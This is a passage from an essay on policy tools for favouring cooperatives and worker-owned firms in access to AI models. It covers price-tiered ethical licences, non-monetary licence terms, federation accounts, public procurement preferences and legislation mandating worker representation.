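Price tiers can tie the terms of access to how a licensee is governed without excluding anyone. *Ethical Licensing for Impact Organisations* gives the example of a cooperative that lets other cooperatives modify and distribute its 3D-printing designs but charges for-profit manufacturers for licenses and technical support. As with nonprofit discounts, a mistake about eligibility then costs only money. Licensors can also ask for contributions other than money. According to the online publication Bot Populi, the Nwulite Obodo license for African language data lets licensors ask users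 from rich countries to pay royalties, share infrastructure or accept stronger copyleft terms.

Some supporters of cooperatives dislike this approach. In the forum discussion that Chris started, one participant compared letting companies take code out of the shared pool to demutualization, the conversion of a cooperative or mutual society to investor ownership. Another replied that the shared version might never exist if developers could not earn money from a commercial one.

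Membership of a federation such as CoopCycle handles the practical problems better than a public license. A federation could open one account with an AI provider and share access with its members. This would favor cooperatives without the provider having to define what a cooperative is, but it would exclude organizations outside the federation, even democratic ones.

Governments can use public procurement to increase demand for worker-owned firms' services. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency suggests directing some of the state's purchasing to certified worker-owned firms. If a city gave such firms some of its contracts for AI services, they would gain business even if their competitors used the same model. The preference would have to comply with procurement law, and it could help only firms that sell something the city needs.

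Legislation reaches the most organizations because a law against a harmful use applies even to people who never accepted a license. Such a law also does not depend on copyright in model weights. A legislature can also require worker representation directly, as Germany does for companies with more than 500 employees. These laws are slow to pass and apply only within the country, but a company subject to them cannot avoid them by downloading a different model.
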